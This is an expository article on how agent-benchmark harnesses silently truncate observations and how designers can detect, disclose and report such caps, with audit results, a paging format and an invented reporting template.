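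Evaluators can avoid using a threshold by reporting a range of scores. In the 200-task example, the agent failed 15 affected tasks, so its score without the cap should lie between 56.5% and 64.0%, provided the longer text wouldn't have made it fail tasks it solved. If another agent's range lies entirely above this one, the cuts can't explain the difference in their scores. If the ranges overlap, the evaluator needs to rerun the affected tasks.

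Evaluators should choose a rule before seeing the scores. Liu cites an earlier audit, *Rollout Cards*, which showed that changing only the reporting rule can reverse rankings on the same runs. None of the 50 code repositories in that audit reported failed or skipped runs.

### What automated audits can and cannot find

Language models can also check benchmarks for mistakes. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built BenchGuard, a system that gives a model the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment configuration for each task. The model looks for contradictions between them. For example, one task's instructions named one data file, but its reference solution used another.

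BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. On 50 biology tasks, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that human experts had identified, for less than $15. The best single model found 13. The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor complaints, so a person still has to sort through them.

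These checks can't detect most cut observations, because the cap is usually part of the harness, which isn't one of the four parts they examine. None of BenchGuard's 14 types of defect covers an observation that the harness shortened. The closest type is a task that the agent can't solve with the information provided, but the auditing model judges this from the task files, not from what reaches the agent.

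One of BenchGuard's rules could hide the problem. The rule requires the auditing model to drop complaints about details that an agent can discover during the run, such as file and column names. This is sensible if the agent sees the full list of names. But if the harness cuts the list off before the column the agent needs, the agent may have no way to discover that column's name, and BenchGuard would still treat it as available.

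BenchGuard can also use the program an agent wrote, its result and the grading log. With these records, Claude Opus 4.6 found 91.7% of the 12 defects, up from 83.3%. But the records don't include the raw and delivered text of each observation. Tu and colleagues also leave websites, operating systems, interactive tool use and code repository repair to future work, and these are the settings where truncated observations matter most.

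An auditor that can run software could check for truncation more thoroughly. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that inspects files, runs code and examines the containers in which tasks run, and applies it to 168 benchmarks. If such an auditor were given the harness and told to look for truncation, it could call a tool both directly and through the harness and compare the two outputs.

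For a fixed cap, a short script can do much of this without a language model. It runs the commands from each reference solution through the harness and lists every output that exceeds the cap. In ALFWorld, it could find the remote-control problem before any agent plays by checking every game for target objects whose locations come after the fifteenth entry.

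## What should benchmark designers fix and report?

Benchmark designers should show the agent every observation in full if it fits in the model's input. If it doesn't fit, they should mark the cut in the text the agent reads, state how much is missing, and give the agent an action that retrieves the rest. A simple program can then check each task for facts that no agent could reach. Designers should report the limit on observation length with their results, along with how often it applied and how much it changed the score.

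### Where to put the notice

Some cuts are unnecessary. The 31 places in the remote-control game take up perhaps 200 tokens, and even the smallest of the default caps listed earlier allows about 1,250. Showing only 15 of them saves very few tokens and makes some games impossible. Cutting a web page of 100,000 tokens can be necessary, but then the agent needs to know what it isn't seeing.

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, propose that any simplification of a benchmark environment is harmless exactly when the interface discloses it to the agent. They audited 34 tools that change records in four benchmarks. In MedAgentBench, which simulates a health-records system, the harness replies that each write request was "accepted and executed successfully", although no code performs the write. The benchmark's paper explains this, but the agent is never told,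 so Bellibatlu and colleagues count the reply as a defect. A code comment or log line doesn't count as disclosure either, because the agent never sees it.

Their audit excluded read-only tools, but the rule is easy to apply to them too. If a cap is described in the harness's documentation but not in the text the agent receives, the cut is undisclosed.

The notice of a limit belongs in the tool's result, with a number. A sentence in the tool's description would satisfy the disclosure rule but may not be enough, because the newest models in Zhao and colleagues' test often ignored a limit stated only there. They never ignored a count in the result itself.

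Truncation notices should also tell the agent how to get the rest of the text, since coding agents usually narrowed their next request after reading such advice. The advice has to work, though. Kerboua and colleagues' harness noted how many lines it had removed from a page, but the agent had no action that could retrieve them. Designers should also inspect the text that reaches the model, because a later layer of software can drop the notice, as Stripe's tool for agents does.

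Agents also need a clear way to report that they can't get the data. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) found conflicting instructions in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the harness's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models wrote their reason for declining in the answer field, which lowered their accuracy.

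### A notice for one desk

*STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026), a later paper from the team behind the Linux fault-diagnosis agent, describes a memory store for coding agents whose response format meets most of these requirements. No tool may shorten its output silently. Each response contains the content, the page number, the total number of pages, whether more exists and how many tokens the agent has left. It also includes a short hint, for example that the function the agent is looking for is on the second of three pages.

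Suppose a harness shows only the first four of the ten objects on the desk in the alarm-clock game. With silent truncation, the agent reads:

```
On the desk 1, you see a pen 1, a bowl 1, an alarmclock 2, a pencil 2.
```

In STRATUM's format, with an invented token budget, it would read:

```
content:      On the desk 1, you see a pen 1, a bowl 1,
              an alarmclock 2, a pencil 2.
page:         1
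total_pages:  3
has_more:     true
tokens_left:  6200
hint:         Objects 1-4 of 10. Enter "next page" for objects 5-8.
```

The object count is an addition to STRATUM's design, which divides text into pages of a fixed number of characters. The page count therefore shows roughly how much text is missing, but not how many objects. An agent needs the number of objects to count the books on the desk or estimate the chance that a keychain is there.

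Designers also need to adapt the hint to the task. Naming the function on a page saves the agent time in a code repository, but in a household game, a hint like "alarmclock 3 is on page 2" would do the agent's searching for it. In that case, the hint should explain how to continue without naming what is on the page.

Designers must also decide whether turning a page counts as a step. With 15 places per page, the agent needs one page turn to see sidetable 2 in the remote-control game, which hardly matters with a limit of 50 steps. In a game that takes nearly all the allowed steps, one extra step could turn a win into a loss. If the benchmark isn't meant to test paging, page turns shouldn't count as steps.

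There is little direct evidence that this format raises scores. In Sehgal and colleagues' experiment, a model given another model's notes found the file responsible for a bug in 21 of 24 trials, and in 6 of 24 without them. Both sets of trials used the same paged tools, so the difference comes from the notes.

### A solver that knows only what the agent knows

Benchmark designers often test a task by replaying a known solution, but the replay can succeed even when the solution depends on a fact that an agent has no way to observe. In the remote-control game with 15 places shown, no agent could have read the name "sidetable 2", but the command "go to sidetable 2" still works, so a replay of the original walkthrough succeeds.

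A stricter replay checks where each name comes from. Let $N(x)$ be the set of object and place names in a text $x$, let $g$ be the task description, and let $\tilde{o}_0, \tilde{o}_1, \dots$ be the observations as the harness delivers them, starting with the opening text. Every action $a_t$ in the solution must satisfy

$$N(a_t) \subseteq N(g) \cup N(\tilde{o}_0) \cup \dots \cup N(\tilde{o}_{t-1})$$

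In words, the solution may use only names that the agent has already read. The walkthrough fails this test at "go to sidetable 2". A failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because another route might reveal the name, so the next step is to run a small search program:

1. Start with the names in the task description and the opening observation.
2. Whenever a response says that more exists, request the next page.
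3. Go to every known place, open whatever is closed and record any new names.
4. Once the program has found the required objects, complete the task using only recorded names.
5. Compare the final state or answer with the correct one.

Step 5 matters most when the task is to answer a question. A program looking for a mug in a silently shortened list reports that there is no mug instead of getting stuck, so only the comparison reveals the problem.

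The program should first run without a step limit, since a failure then usually means that some fact is unreachable. A second run with the limit shows whether a systematic search is fast enough. In the remote-control game, the search is too slow even with the full list. A designer may accept that, but should know that the result depends partly on luck.

No short program can repair software, so benchmarks that use code repositories need a weaker check. A script can confirm that the agent's viewing tools can display every line that the reference fix changes and the full error message from the failing test. This shows that the agent could have read this information, but it does not show that a good programmer would know to look for it.

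### Success if and only if the agent has the ability

The solver is one way to test task validity. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a valid task as one that an agent can solve if and only if it has the target capability. The checklist separates task validity from outcome validity, which means that the grader's verdict matches what the agent achieved.

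"If and only if" means that an agent with the ability must be able to succeed and an agent without it must fail. The airline part of tau-bench does not meet the second condition. In 38% of its tasks, the right response is to change nothing, for example because a ticket is non-refundable, so an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues found that this agent outscored one based on GPT-4o.

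An unreachable object violates the first demand, because an agent with perfect household skills still fails. It may also violate the second, because a model that saw the game in training might go straight to sidetable 2. The only agents to pass would then be those that guessed or remembered the object's location.

Four checklist items bear on this case:

| Checklist item | Would it catch the shortened list of places? |
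|---|---|
| T.7, verify the correct answers | No, because the remote control really is on sidetable 2 |
| T.8, verify the task setup | Yes, if the reviewer reads the text that reaches the agent |
| T.9, provide an automatic solver | Only if the solver is limited to names it has read |
| T.10, inspect outliers in pilot runs | Probably, if every agent fails an easy game |

T.10 works less well on hard benchmarks, where repeated failure looks normal. It can also miss a problem if a few agents guess the hidden name.

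Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found task-validity problems in seven. Of the six newly discovered faults they highlight, most raise scores and only one lowers them. In that case, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points. Designers may look harder for shortcuts than for missing information, because a suspiciously high score attracts attention and a low one just makes the test look difficult.

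If a designer can't remove a flaw, items R.7 to R.9 of the checklist call for documenting any attempt to reduce it and giving evidence of the flaw's effect. For a cap on observations, the obvious evidence is a second score measured with a higher cap or no cap.

### One common harness, or each model's own?

Leaderboard designers must also choose a harness, which determines the cap on observation length, the truncation notice and how old text is handled. Some evaluators use the same harness for every model, while others test each model in its developer's own harness, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models or Codex for OpenAI's.

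A common harness helps show what caused a difference in scores. If one model scores 80% with a cap of 100,000 characters and another scores 70% with a cap of 16,000, we can't tell whether the model or the cap made the difference. If both have the same tools, prompts and cap, the difference comes from how the models behave in that harness. Such comparisons used to be rare. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of their nine benchmarks had ever been tested with the same harness on at least four of the models they studied. They filled this gap with 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000.

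Their results also show the weakness of the approach. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Whichever harness an evaluator picked as the common one would have favoured one company's models. A harness that fits everything may also fit nothing very well. Their general-purpose harness lost to a specialised one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. (Some gaps of this kind come from the grader, as Liu's regrading of HAL's airline test showed.)

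The case for a model's own harness is that people use the model that way, and CORE-Bench Hard illustrates what a common harness can miss. According to the HAL team's announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they had just published a score for Claude Opus 4.5 when the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that a harness built on Claude Code did far better. HAL's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, together with the front page of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, give these scores:

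| Model | CORE-Agent, the specialised harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.5 initially scored 42.2%, which badly understated what it could do. After the team corrected grading errors by hand, the model reached 95.5% with Claude Code, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

The two models also swap ranks between the harnesses. All the automatic scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's lead with CORE-Agent is only four tasks and could be chance. The other model's swing from 9 points behind with CORE-Agent to 36 points ahead with the other harness is too large to be chance. But the harnesses differ in many ways, so we can't tell from these scores whether the cap on observations contributed to the swing.

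OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends using the strongest credible harness to test whether a model can do something at all, and a shared harness, or a small set of them chosen in advance, to compare models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness condensed old text to keep the relevant parts, so a harness without that feature would understate the model's ability. These recommendations seem right, although the same document suggests OpenAI's own Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. A harness built by one competitor could easily suit that competitor's models best, just as BrowserUse and SeeAct suit different models.

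Testing all models in a common harness measures something different from testing each in its own, and reporting both results would show whether the choice of harness changes the ranking. If the ranking stays the same, a reader can trust it more. If it changes, each ranking applies only to the models in the harnesses used.

Running every model in every harness, as in the table above, is better still. Claude Code helped one model and apparently hurt the other, so the match between model and harness matters. If it had raised both by 30 points, it would just be better software for this test. To measure the effect of truncation, an evaluator also needs runs within each harness that differ only in the cap.

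The main objection is cost. The average price of one evaluation on HAL ranged from $13 to more than $450, depending on the benchmark, and Kapoor and colleagues could afford only single runs in most cases. An evaluator on a small budget can at least report the settings behind each score. A coding leaderboard from Snorkel AI, for instance, lists the harness, its version and the reasoning effort beside each model. GPT-6 Astra appears twice in its top four, and the labels show that the two entries used different versions of Codex and different effort levels.

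### What benchmark papers disclose

Published papers often leave out even basic details of the harness. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced static ones, such as sets of exam questions. A single auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields, using the paper and its public code repository. The averages were:

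| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (version, subset, grader) | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The harness field, which static benchmarks don't have, slightly raises the agent average, contrary to what Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest, since the other four fields average 0.36. The gap between agent and static benchmarks comes from cost, identity and failures.

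Part of the cost gap may come from inconsistent scoring. The papers for MBPP, a static coding benchmark, and SWE-bench both reported training compute, but MBPP got full marks for cost on that basis while SWE-bench got zero. If MBPP had also got zero, the static average would be 0.59. The auditor also scored two of the agent benchmarks from an abstract and a repository page because the full text didn't load. With twelve papers and one auditor, the exact figures don't mean much, but the finding that none of the eight agent papers reported what its runs cost is fairly robust.

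The audit did not check whether papers reported observation limits. Under "harness", the auditor looked for the name and version of the harness, the system prompt, the list of tools, the stopping rule and an exact identifier for the environment's software. The accompanying form for reporting a run has an entry for the maximum length of the model's output, but not for the maximum length of its input or for how the harness handles old observations. A paper could therefore receive a full score without mentioning that it cut every page at 5,000 tokens.

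Naming the exact version of the harness helps somewhat, because a reader can look up the default cap in its code. But this fails if the evaluators changed the default, as Arjmandi did, and it doesn't show how often the cap applied. Of the audited papers, AgentBench seems to come closest to reporting this, with a table of failures that counts runs that exceeded the context limit. OpenAI's list of details to report includes the harness and the budget of turns, tokens and time, but not observation caps.

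### A reporting template

A short table would fill this gap. The example below is for PantryText, an invented benchmark of 240 household tasks, and all its numbers are invented.

| What to report | Entry for PantryText (invented) |
|---|---|
| Cap and unit | 25 objects per list, no cap on other text |
| Part kept | The first 25 objects, in the same order in every run |
| Notice text | "Objects 1-25 of 40. Enter 'next page' for the rest." |
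| Recovery actions | "next page", which uses one of the 60 steps. The scripted solver completes all 240 tasks within the limit |
| History policy | Full history kept, and no run filled the context window |
| Observations shortened | 216 of 7,200 (3%) |
| Tasks affected | 48 of 240 (20%) |
| Score without a cap | 70.0% overall, 62.5% on the affected tasks |
| Score with the cap | 65.0% overall, 37.5% on the affected tasks |

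Reporting only the share of observations that the harness shortened would make the cap look harmless. That share was 3%, but the shortened observations were spread over 48 tasks, a fifth of the total. The agent solved 18 of those tasks with the cap and 30 without it.

The scripted solver completed every task with the cap in place, so the agent could have found all the missing facts. It probably either didn't open the next page or ran out of steps after doing so. If the solver had failed on 12 tasks, the designer would have needed to repair those tasks before publishing any score.

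The 65.0% score is more relevant to readers who plan to run the agent in this harness, and the 70.0% score to readers whose own software shows whole lists. A third score, with a cap of 10 objects for example, would show how quickly performance falls as the cap gets smaller.

Most of the table needs no extra runs, because the harness can measure each observation before and after shortening it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines each for SWE-agent and a web-agent harness that record the settings at the end of every run, and a few more lines could add these lengths. Only the second score adds substantial cost, which a designer can reduce by rerunning just the tasks with long observations, under both conditions.
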